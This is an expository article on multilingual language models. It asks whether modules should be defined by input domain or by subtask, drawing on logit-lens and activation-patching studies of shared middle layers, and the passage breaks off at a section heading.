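# Shared Middle Layers in Multilingual Language Models and the Limits of Defining Modules by Input Domain

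## Background: two ways to define a module in a language model

A module of a neural network is a group of the network's parts that a researcher can describe, test and remove as a unit. Programmers build software out of modules, but a trained neural network is a large set of numbers with no marked divisions. Researchers who want modules must either look for them after training or train the network to be modular. Both approaches need a rule for deciding which parts belong together.

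The input-domain criterion groups parts into one module if the same kind of input activates them, so the parts active on legal text form a legal module. The subtask criterion groups parts into one module if they do the same piece of work, whatever the input. On much material, the two criteria pick out roughly the same groups. Multilingual language models, which are trained on text in many languages, are an exception. Their first and last layers treat languages differently, while their middle layers largely use the same internal parts for all of them. This sharing is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a model contains an English module, a French module and so on. How hard depends on how much the layers share and on exactly what each criterion requires.

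### From tokens to a next-word prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined the Llama-2 family of models, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model begins by looking up each token in a table, the embedding, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per vocabulary entry. The vectors have 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. At this stage the English "flower" and the Chinese "花" are separate tokens with separate vectors.

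The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2 and 80 in the largest. A layer does not replace the vector at a position but adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in this form, with slightly different symbols:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector at one position after layer l, a⁽ˡ⁾ is what the layer's attention block adds, and m⁽ˡ⁾ is what its feed-forward block adds. The running total h⁽ˡ⁾ is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. All layers communicate through this stream, which does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer adds something that cancels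 it.

Attention moves information from one position to another. Each attention block has several heads, and each head computes a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at the current position. In the prompt "The opposite of difficult is", attention has to carry information from "opposite" and "difficult" to the last position, because the model predicts the next word there.

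The feed-forward block consists of neurons and processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for a value that comes out of the block's non-linear function. Neuron i multiplies the residual stream by its own input weights, the non-linear function turns the result into an activation nᵢ, and the neuron adds nᵢwᵢ to the stream, where wᵢ is a fixed output vector. The block adds the sum of these terms. A neuron with activation zero adds nothing, so a researcher can switch one off by setting its activation to zero.

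After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This yields a score zₜ, called a logit, for every token t in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. Since the unembedding is a linear operation on a sum, each head and neuron contributes separately and directly to every score, if we treat the scaling in the normalisation as a constant. For example, we can define "a unit that writes French words" fairly exactly as a unit whose output vector, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, raises the scores of French tokens.

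### A text generator has no output classes

Much of the research on splitting networks into modules concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. These classes define the modules. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) describes how to find the section of an image network responsible for a single output class and convert it into a yes-or-no classifier. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) defines the goal as modules that each correspond to a class and contain only the weights necessary for it. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, pursue the same goal with a training objective that rewards similar activations for samples of the same class, dissimilar activations for samples of different classes, and few active neurons. In the best case, the modules averaged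 2.1% of the size of the original network. All of these experiments used image networks, and Ngo and colleagues left transformers to future work.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) formalized the class-based idea in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. They count a classifier as decomposable if its components, when recombined, agree with the original on inputs near the boundaries between classes, and if the components differ enough from one another. Agreement alone was too easy to achieve. On BERT, an older language model used as a text classifier, one pruning method produced per-class components that, when recombined, disagreed with the original on about 1% of near-boundary inputs but overlapped by 99.4%. The method had kept nearly the same subnetwork for every class, so it had not decomposed the model.

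The sense in which an image network has a part for recognising cats is hard to apply to a model that writes text. The last step of Llama-2 is technically a choice among 32,000 classes, one per token, and someone could try to find a module for each. But a token like "the" may be the right continuation of a recipe or of a proof, so its module would have to include parts of everything. Modules for tokens would also split what belongs together, since the same answer may come out as "flower" or as "花".

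A natural substitute is to label the inputs. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) gives every training text a domain label and lets a language model form one specialised module per domain, plus one module that all domains share. The method compares the domains' gradients, meaning the changes that training on each domain's texts would make to the weights. A group of weights is assigned more strongly to the shared module when several domains' gradients point in similar directions, and to a single domain's module when that domain's gradient is large and points in a different direction from the others. Meng and colleagues include the shared module because penalties on similarity between classes, such as the one Ngo and colleagues use, can discourage useful sharing.

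However, their notion of a domain is very broad. A domain may be a kind of text such as legal writing, a skill such as mathematical reasoning, or a single fact. The six domains in their synthetic test have names like COPY, REVERSE and ADD, which are operations. With a definition this broad, "one module per domain" can mean either criterion, depending on what the person who wrote the labels meant.

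Using labels also requires already knowing the right categories. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, point out that nobody knows in advance which functions form modules in a language model, so they search for groups of neurons and groups of texts at the same time. This is label-agnostic modularisation, which means dividing a trained network into modules without using output classes or task labels. It usually relies on a clustering algorithm, which needs a measure of how similar two units are. Choosing that measure again means choosing between the two criteria, because units can be similar in what activates them or in what they do.

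### Measuring each criterion

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, studied this choice in simple feed-forward networks. They call a similarity measure "upstream" if it compares how two units respond to variations in the input, and "downstream" if it compares how changes in the two units affect the output. They clustered the units of each hidden layer using each of eight measures. Clusterings from different upstream measures were mostly similar, as were those from different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusterings had little in common. So the two approaches can produce different modules even in networks that don't process language.

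The simplest measure for the input-domain criterion is the difference between a unit's mean activation over texts from domain A and its mean activation over texts from domain B. If the difference is large, the unit belongs to one of the domains by this criterion. With more than two domains, a ratio is more convenient. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, divide a neuron's mean activation in one domain by the sum of its means across all K domains. A neuron with no preference has a ratio of 1/K in every domain, and a neuron active in only one domain has a ratio of 1 there.

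The subtask criterion calls for ablation, an intervention that switches off part of a model to see what stops working. If removing either of two units spoils the same answers and leaves the rest intact, that is a reason to put both in one module. Armstrong and colleagues record the effects of ablation in a damage matrix, with a row for each group of neurons they switch off and a column for each domain they test. From every entry they subtract the damage done by switching off an equal number of random neurons, because even random ablation can lower performance. One of their models, Llama-3.2-3B, solved 37.3% of a set of school mathematics problems when intact and 29.3% after losing a random 2% of its neurons.

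The selectivity of an ablation is how much more it harms its target than anything else. Many papers use the same word for a different quantity, how much more a unit activates on some inputs than on others. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, treat such differences in activation as only a proxy for modularity. They borrow their standard, double dissociation, from neuroscience. It requires that damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and that damage to a second part does the reverse.

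Ablation also has weaknesses. A failure pattern shows which answers depend on a unit, but the researcher still has to infer what the unit contributes to them. The pattern also depends on the test prompts, and there is no agreed measure for summarising the results. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured the specialisation of two connected sub-networks in three ways and considered none entirely satisfactory, though the results broadly agreed. They also found that wiring is a poor substitute for either criterion, because two sub-networks with few connections between them could still show almost no division of labour. Specialisation rose sharply only when the connections became extremely sparse.

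### Why the criteria usually agree, and why languages can separate them

A unit that is active only on records of chess games probably does chess-related computation, because processing those records involves little else and other text seldom requires it. When a kind of text and a kind of computation occur together like this, the unit belongs to the same module whether we define modules by input or by function, and no experiment on ordinary text can distinguish the two definitions.

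Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a larger scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In six models, they estimated which neurons most affected the answers to each of 46 tasks from four areas (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). Selecting neurons by their effect on output is closer to the subtask criterion, but the resulting groups still corresponded to the four areas. Replacing the activations of one task's top neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same area by 25.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 points for tasks in other areas.

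Tasks in the same area also share vocabulary, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The physical problems mention objects and materials, and the social ones mention people and feelings, so the grouping could reflect the words alone. To check this, they used GPT-2, an old model that can represent the meanings of such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, which is decent evidence that shared words are not the whole explanation. But subject matter is still correlated with the work the tasks require, so a researcher who sorted neurons by the texts that activate them might well arrive at a similar map.

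The two definitions do not always agree. Armstrong and colleagues identified the neurons most specific to each of four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code). Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, all written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random removal did, depending on the model. When the English neurons were removed, the drop was at most 13 points, and there was none in the smallest model. A neuron can therefore be labelled "code" because code activates it most, yet still contribute to solving English word problems. This is partly because mathematics was not among the four domains, so "code neuron" only meant a neuron that responds more to code than to ordinary text in three languages.

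Languages make it easier to separate the input domain from the task than code and mathematics do, because the same task can be written in different tokens. Finding the opposite of a word is nearly the same problem in English and in French, even though the two prompts may share almost no tokens. An experimenter can change either the language or the task while keeping the other fixed, but can't do either with chess.

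### A six-unit example

An imaginary network answers four prompts. Two are in English and ask for the opposite of "difficult" ("easy") and a synonym for it ("hard"). The other two are in French and ask for the opposite of "difficile" ("facile") and a synonym for it ("dur"). The network has six units, each either off (0) or on (1). Two detect the prompt's language, two compute an operation on the word's meaning, and two write the answer in a particular language. Each detector switches on the writer for its language, and a correct answer requires the right detector, operation and writer together.

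A unit's language difference is the gap between its mean activations on the English and French prompts. Its operation difference is the gap between its mean activations on the antonym and synonym prompts. The table gives both as absolute values.

| Unit | English antonym | English synonym | French antonym | French synonym | Language difference | Operation difference | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
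| English detector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | both English prompts |
| French detector | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | both French prompts |
| Antonym unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | both antonym prompts |
| Synonym unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | both synonym prompts |
| English writer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | both English prompts |
| French writer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | both French prompts |

The antonym unit has a mean of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 in both English and French, so its language difference is 0. Its mean is 1 on antonym prompts and 0 on synonym prompts, so its operation difference is 1. If the unit is switched off, the network no longer produces "easy" and "facile" but still produces "hard" and "dur". By the subtask criterion, the unit is a very clear module, though a very small one. The input-domain criterion, with languages as the domains, does not identify it as a module. That criterion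 groups the detectors and writers into an English pair and a French pair, and leaves out the two units that operate on meaning.

A unit that is always off or always on has a language difference of 0, even though it isn't shared in any interesting sense. We need the operation difference, or better, the ablation, to show that the antonym unit does the same job in both languages.

If we drop two of the prompts and keep only the English antonym and the French synonym, the antonym unit is on for the English prompt and off for the French one, exactly like the English detector. Both of its differences are now 1, and removing it spoils the only remaining English answer. As in the chess example, the criteria agree because the test no longer includes a case on which they could disagree.

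Even the full set of four prompts cannot distinguish the English detector from the English writer. One handles input and the other output, but they are active on the same prompts, and ablating either one causes the same failures. A French prompt that asks for an English answer would separate them, if the network could handle it, because it would activate the English writer with the French detector instead of the English one. Ablation can distinguish units by subtask only if some prompt requires one subtask without the other.

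Armstrong and colleagues found that removing the neurons most specific to a language greatly damaged predictions in that language and barely affected the others. Across three models, the average damage to the neurons' own domain ranged from 1.82 to 3.37 nats, while the average damage elsewhere was within 0.06 nats of zero. (Nats measure prediction error on a logarithmic scale. An increase of one nat means that the model's probability for the correct token has fallen, on average, by a factor of about 2.7.) This result is compatible with sharing, because the imaginary network would show the same pattern. Removing its French detector and French writer would make both French prompts fail and leave both English ones working, even though the two languages share every operation on meaning. Ranking neurons by their preference for a language finds the parts that differ between languages but reveals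 little about the parts they share. Armstrong and colleagues also report that the Spanish and Chinese neurons sit mostly in the last layers, where one would expect to find writers.

Real networks are less tidy, partly because their natural parts may not be single units. Suppose that instead of a separate English detector and antonym unit, the network has one unit that carries the sum of their activations and another that carries the difference. On the four prompts, in the order of the table, the sum unit has the values 2, 1, 1 and 0, so its language difference and operation difference are both 1. The difference unit is also equally mixed. Half the sum of the two units gives the English detector's activation and half their difference gives the antonym unit's, but inspecting units one at a time would not show this.

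Saha and colleagues showed this in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, ablating individual neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00 for a pair of unrelated tasks. The score rose to 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space and to 0.47 after a more general linear transformation. The residual stream is especially susceptible to this problem because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate it together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's behaviour. Single neurons in the feed-forward blocks are safer units because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately, but they can also be mixtures.

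Units can also be shared between languages to different degrees. Suppose the antonym unit has an activation of 1.0 on the English antonym prompt but only 0.6 on the French one. Its English mean is still 0.5 and its French mean is now 0.3, so the language difference is 0.2. Its mean is 0.8 on antonym prompts and 0 on synonym prompts, so the operation difference is 0.8. The unit is still much more an antonym unit than an English unit, but its activation now depends somewhat on language. A language-agnostic unit is active and performs the same function whichever language the text is in, so this unit is largely but not completely language-agnostic.

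How English the unit looks depends partly on the formula. Its English share, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. That would clear their threshold of 0.60 for a strong preference, but they set the threshold for four domains, where a neutral neuron scores 0.25. With two domains, a neutral neuron already scores 0.5. Béna and Goodman divide the difference between two scores by their sum, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for language and 0.8/0.8 = 1 for the operation. The same unit can therefore look somewhat English, noticeably English or purely like an antonym unit, depending on the measure.

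The activations alone also don't show what the weaker French response means. An activation of 0.6 may be enough to produce "facile", in which case removing the unit would spoil both antonym answers, as before. Alternatively, another unit, active only in French, may supply the remaining 0.4. Removing the shared unit would then spoil the English answer but perhaps only weaken the French one, and the operation would be partly shared and partly specific to French. The antonym unit's mean activation is the same in both networks, but an ablation could distinguish them.

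## Decoding the middle layers with the logit lens

The units of the imaginary network came with labels. A real model offers only vectors of several thousand numbers, and it isn't obvious how anyone could tell whether such a vector is English, Chinese or neither. The logit lens is a cheap way to find out which word a vector favours. It takes the residual stream after some layer l and applies the model's final word-prediction step to it early:

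z⁽ˡ⁾ = U · norm(h⁽ˡ⁾)

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the normalisation just before it. The softmax function then turns the scores z⁽ˡ⁾ into probabilities P⁽ˡ⁾. At the last layer, P⁽ˡ⁾ is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing to the stream. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used it to test the common belief that models like Llama-2 translate foreign text into English, work on it in English and translate the result back.

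### From "fleur" to "花"

English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%. That is still 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens, enough for the model to handle simple Chinese. Wendler and colleagues tested the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Their main difficulty was that many tokens belong to no single language. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. They therefore wrote prompts with only one sensible next word, and chose words whose language is unmistakable. In the translation task, the prompt lists four words with their translations and then gives a fifth word alone. In the repetition task, the model only has to copy a word. In the cloze task, it fills a gap in a sentence, such as one about something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift.

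The word lists contained 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Every Chinese word was a single token with a single-token English translation, so the lens gives the probability of each directly. Most Russian words and many German and French ones take several tokens. For these, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, and dropped any word that began with the same token as its English translation.

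One prompt gives the Chinese translations of the French words "vertu", "siège", "neige" and "montagne", then leaves "fleur" for the model to translate. The smallest model's final layer correctly favours "花", but several layers earlier the lens decodes "flower", although the prompt contains no English. The average over 353 translation prompts into Chinese shows the same pattern. Neither the Chinese word nor the English word has noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rises sharply around the middle and then declines. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes it and rises steeply in the last five layers.

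For the largest model, Wendler and colleagues divided the process into three phases:

| Layers | Spread of the decoded distribution | Leading word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

Entropy measures the distribution's spread. An even distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits, so at 14 bits the lens gives almost no information about which token is likely. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of one bit, and an even choice among four has two bits.

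The pattern held for all three model sizes and nearly all tasks and languages. The exception was repeating Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is shorter when a language has single tokens for its words. Their Estonian test fits this explanation poorly, because only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet the Estonian word also overtook the English one in the intermediate layers on the repetition task. Perhaps copying a word requires less of the processing that happens in the middle layers.

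### Input, concept and output spaces

It would be natural to conclude that Llama-2 thinks of the English word first. Wendler and colleagues resisted this conclusion because of a geometric measurement. They compared the residual stream with the output vectors uₜ that the unembedding matrix holds for each token, and defined a quantity they call token energy:

E(h)² = mean over t of cos²(h, uₜ) / mean over s, t of cos²(uₛ, uₜ)

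The numerator measures how closely h aligns with the tokens' output vectors, and the denominator does the same for a typical token. When E is low, most of h points in directions that have little effect on the next word. In the largest model, E was about 20% until layer 70, even where the lens gave "flower" a high probability. It then rose to about 30%, just as the leading word changed from English to Chinese.

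On this basis, they proposed that the model passes through three spaces. In the input space, it combines tokens into words and words into larger units. In the concept space, the vector represents a meaning, along with context and information about the target language. In the output space, the model expresses the meaning as a word and discards information it doesn't need to predict the next token. English words rank highest in the middle layers because their output vectors happen to lie closer to the concepts.

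A toy version with three coordinates, adapted from the paper's sketch, illustrates the last step. Let the first coordinate stand for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second for the concept of a flower and the third for everything else. Suppose the output vector of "flower" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and that of "花" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A middle-layer state of (0, 10, 30) has a language coordinate of zero, so it represents neither an English word nor a Chinese one. If we leave out the normalisation, its logits are still 8 for "flower" and 6 for "花", because the output vector of "flower" has the larger concept coordinate. The lens therefore makes the English word e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. If later layers then raise the language coordinate to 10, the logits become 2 for "flower" and 14 for "花", and the Chinese word becomes the more probable one.

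The toy example also shows that we can't tell from the leading word whether a state contains an English word or a concept. A state of (−6, 8, 30) does contain the vector for "flower", and the English logit is again higher, at 10 against 0. Token energy doesn't rule out this possibility either. The large third coordinate keeps it low in both cases, so an English word and a concept look much alike when either is accompanied by plenty of other information.

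If the phases are real, the model divides naturally by depth into groups of parts that perform different subtasks. One group processes the input, another determines the content of the output, and a third expresses that content in a particular language. The subtask criterion would identify these groups. The input-domain criterion, with languages as the domains, would instead divide the model into a French module, a Chinese module and so on, each spanning all the layers. Nothing in the logit lens results suggests that such modules exist.

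But the lens decodes only the running total at one position, so it can't show which neurons produced it. Neurons active only on French and neurons active only on German could write the same vector for the concept of a flower, and the lens would decode the same word. The results are therefore good evidence that different languages arrive at a common representation, but weaker evidence that they use the same parts of the model to get there. The results also don show how the first half of the model works. If the lens decodes nothing from French or German there, it can't show whether those layers treat the two languages differently.

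### An English module or a common one

If Llama-2 does translate everything into English, its middle layers are an English module with translators before and after it. This seems to rescue the input-domain criterion only partly, because the module is also active on French and Chinese text, so comparing its activations across languages would not identify it as English. To keep the label, we would have to define a part's input as what it receives from earlier layers rather than the text given to the model. Even then, the middle layers would contain no French module, and the only French parts would be the translators at the two ends.

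If the concept reading is right, the middle layers are not specific to any language. The criterion can still identify language modules near the input and output, but not in the middle, which it might instead divide by subject, such as law and chess.

On either reading, one group of middle-layer parts serves all languages, and French has no separate group of its own. The readings differ on what that group processes, and therefore on whether "English" is the right name for it. So the dispute matters less for module boundaries than its prominence suggests.

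Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the models' middle-layer representations are closest to English. They tested open-ended writing instead of single words, using 720 sentences generated by each of four models. For each word, GPT-4o judged whether the lens had decoded an exact English translation or a close synonym. In Mandarin, it had for 71% of the words from Gemma-2-27B, whose developers list English as its only language, 69% from Mixtral-8x22B, 55% from Llama-3.1-70B, and 41% from Aya-23-35B, which covers 23 languages. The test is fairly lenient because it accepts synonyms and some words are spelled the same in English and the other language.

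The type of word also mattered. In Llama and Aya generally, nouns and verbs often passed through English, but articles and prepositions seldom did. For example, while Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens decoded "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it decoded no English equivalent before "du" or "le". This is evidence against the view that the model first composes an English sentence, which would include articles and prepositions. Schut and colleagues conclude that the model handles grammatical words in the language of the prompt. If so, the input-domain criterion would apply to a small part of the processing in the middle layers. However, "du" has no single English equivalent, and a word-matching test may miss such cases.

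Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal states. They computed a steering vector for a topic, roughly the average state on sentences about it minus the average state on other sentences, and added the vector while the model was generating text. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. They argue that every language should supply equally good vectors if the concept space is truly universal. A sceptic could reply that a model that has seen far more English may simply represent English sentences more accurately, and so yield a cleaner vector. Vectors for the same topic from different languages were still very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

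Word order provides a sharper test. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) applied the lens to translations between languages that order their words differently. When Llama 3 translates the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, the noun comes before the adjective. At the point where the French noun comes next, the lens decoded "apple", although an English sentence would continue with "red". From French to German, it decoded "red", as German word order requires. So the lens tends to decode English words from the middle layers in the target language's order, even where English order differs. The model could still be using English as a word-by-word pivot, but that is a much weaker claim than that it translates the sentence into English and works there.

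### Models with other dominant languages

If English comes first only because it dominates the training text, a model trained on a different mixture should favour a different language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) ran Chinese and English Wikipedia sentences through several models and estimated which language the decoded tokens belonged to. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) tracked 13 languages across 54 translation tasks. The table combines their results with those of *Separating Syntax from Language*.

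| Model | Main training language | What the lens favours in the middle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Llama-3 | English | English | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1-8B | English | English | Trinley and colleagues |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Chinese, even on English text | Wu and colleagues |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | English, then Chinese | Chinese | Trinley and colleagues |
| Aya-23-8B | balanced | several languages, English strongest | Trinley and colleagues |
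| BLOOM | fairly balanced | no clear language | Wu and colleagues |
| mGPT | balanced | no English signal | *Separating Syntax from Language* |

Models with a large share of Japanese in their training show the same tendency. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared English-dominated models with models further trained in a second language and models trained from scratch on mostly non-English text. According to Schut and colleagues' summary of the paper, two models with extensive Japanese training leaned towards Japanese.

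Both readings can account for a change of dominant language, since a Chinese-trained model could translate into Chinese or have concepts that lie nearer to Chinese. BLOOM is more informative. Its middle layers mostly decode to symbols without clear meaning, so no pivot language is visible. Yet Wu and colleagues compared its internal states on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and found that translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. A model can therefore represent two languages similarly without those representations decoding to a recognisable third language. I think this is the best lens-era evidence for the concept reading, though similar vectors need not come from the same neurons.

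Aya-23 is harder to interpret. When it translated from English to Chinese, the lens also decoded Japanese words in layers 20 to 27, which Trinley and colleagues attribute to the relationship between the languages. Shared characters may contribute, although the word list was designed to keep overlap low. Across their three models, the output language also affected the decoded languages more than the input language did, significantly changing the probabilities of 12 of the 13 languages, compared with 7 for the input language. This is a problem for any criterion that sorts parts of a model by input text, because some of what looks like a response to the input language may be preparation for writing the output language.

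Newer models mostly repeat the pattern, though the layer at which it appears varies. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese. In *OpenSeal* (2026), a model for Southeast Asian languages went through an English-dominated phase around layer 24 on Chinese cloze prompts, at every training stage examined. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked the rank of the correct answer rather than the language of the decoded words. Within each model, the answer's rank improved along very similar curves in all languages. This measure is closer to the subtask criterion because it tracks progress toward the answer rather than which words the intermediate states resemble.

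### Code, arithmetic and images

Wu and colleagues extended the idea beyond languages. They borrowed the name "semantic hub" from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates meaning from vision, hearing and other senses. They hypothesized that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another whatever their form, and that the model's dominant language can be used to interpret the resulting space.

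When Llama-3 processed the start of an equation, such as "8=5+", the English number word was about as probable as the numeral the model would eventually write, until about layer 25. At a comma in a Python list, the middle layers favoured the word "and", although the program needed another list item. When Llama-2 was about to write a function argument, the name of the argument's role, such as "end", appeared in earlier layers than the actual expression. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes similar lens work on two other Llama-family models, in which English remained the implicit pivot for code.

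The evidence is weaker for images and sounds. The image model LLaVA turns patches of a picture into vectors that it processes alongside text. On plain red, green, blue and black images, the word the lens found nearest to a patch was the right colour name at most slightly over 20% of the time, which is low but far above chance for a whole vocabulary. In an audio model, matching sounds and labels also had more similar states than mismatched ones.

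These results matter for the input-domain criterion because people propose modules for domains such as code and mathematics. If a Python comma and an English "and" lead to similar states, a module limited to code-specific components is likely to omit some of the components the model uses to process code. But Python code contains English comments and variable names, and the two languages appear together in training documents, so overlap between them is less surprising than overlap between French and Chinese.

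### What the lens cannot show

The lens ranks vocabulary items for every state. A state may hold a plan, a grammatical relation or an instruction about the target language that corresponds to no token, but the lens still returns the nearest words. Words that span several tokens are also harder to decode. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) scores a longer word by feeding its correct tokens to the model one by one and decoding at each step. *LinguaMap* (2026) reassembles whole words before identifying their language. Neither method helps when languages share a script, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reported "non-English" tokens because it could not separate Japanese from Chinese.

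Decoding also works best near the output, where the vectors are in the form that the unembedding matrix was trained on. An early layer that can't be decoded may still be doing a lot of computation in a different form. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a transformation for each layer that maps its state to the final layer's state. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided it because a method that learns to predict the final Chinese word from a middle state will tend to produce Chinese, which would erase the English signal they were looking for.

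Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, measured how much the result depends on this choice by applying three methods to the same internal states. The ordinary lens gave considerable probability to English, while the tuned lens favoured the languages of the task. The third method ignored vocabulary and matched each vector to the language whose typical cluster of states was closest. It also found much less English than the ordinary lens, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so there is no way to check which method is right.

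This weakens the claim that the middle layers are English more than the claim that they are shared. The strength of the English signal depends on the decoding method, whereas the similarity between translations in BLOOM was measured without decoding into words. However, in one model, OLMo-2, the clustering method could confidently assign states to separate languages in almost every layer, so shared meaning and recognisable language can evidently coexist.

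Finally, a decoded word may have no effect on the output. "Flower" might be a by-product that later layers don't use to produce "花". Wu and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding the vector difference between two English number words to the state of a model completing "4=1+3". At the best settings, in over 90% of cases, the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1". They also steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well with the English words "good" and "bad" as with the equivalent words in those languages.

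Later layers can therefore use a vector derived from English, but this doesn't show that they rely on one when nobody has added it. Patching, which copies a state from one prompt into another, is a more direct test. Qian and Scherrer (2026) used it in *Language Defaults Before Content* and found an English default one layer before the content became available. Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku also point to English as the default output.

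## Editing activations to separate concept from language

Unlike the logit lens, activation patching uses the model's own remaining layers to decode a state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output.

The researcher first runs the model on a source prompt S and saves the residual stream at one position after some layer j. They then run a target prompt T as far as the same layer and replace the vector at the corresponding position:

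h⁽ʲ⁾(T) ← h⁽ʲ⁾(S)

After the swap, the remaining layers run as usual. If the output changes, those layers use some of what differs between the two vectors. A single swap can't show which part they use, because it replaces the whole vector. Identifying that part requires two prompts that differ in known ways.

### Book or lemon, in Italian or Chinese

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, built such prompts for the smallest Llama-2. A typical source prompt shows five German words with their Italian translations and ends with the German word for "book". The target prompt shows five French words with their Chinese translations and ends with the French word for "lemon". The output can therefore be the word for "book" or "lemon" in either Italian or Chinese. For each of these four combinations, Dumas and colleagues summed the probabilities of all tokens that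 could begin a suitable word, including synonyms, and averaged over 200 prompt pairs.

They first copied the state at the last position, where the model predicts the answer, one layer at a time.

| Layer of the copy | Favoured answer | Concept comes from | Output language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon) | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon) | target prompt | source prompt |
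| 17–31 | "libro" (book) | source prompt | source prompt |

The model produces "limone", which is not the correct answer to either prompt, because the state copied at layers 12 to 16 already specifies Italian but doesn't yet contain the concept of a book. The later layers get the concept of a lemon from the French word in the target prompt and express it in Italian. Before layer 12, the state at this position seems to indicate only that an answer belongs there. Dumas and colleagues checked this with source prompts that paired random words in random languages, which left no translation task to infer. Copying states from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not harm the model's translation of the target prompt.

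So in this task the output language appears before the concept, and an experimenter can change the language without changing the concept. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the reverse order, so this order isn't a general rule. The "limone" effect was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, where the two steps probably overlap more.

The missing combination is "书", the Chinese word for "book". To get it, Dumas and colleagues had to replace the concept without changing the output language, so they copied the state at the end of the word to be translated instead of the state at the end of the prompt. They overwrote this position at layer j and every later layer, because the concept reaches the last position over several layers. When the overwriting began between layers 0 and 15, the model gave "书" a very high probability. After that, information about the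 original word had already reached the last position.

### Averaging a concept over five languages

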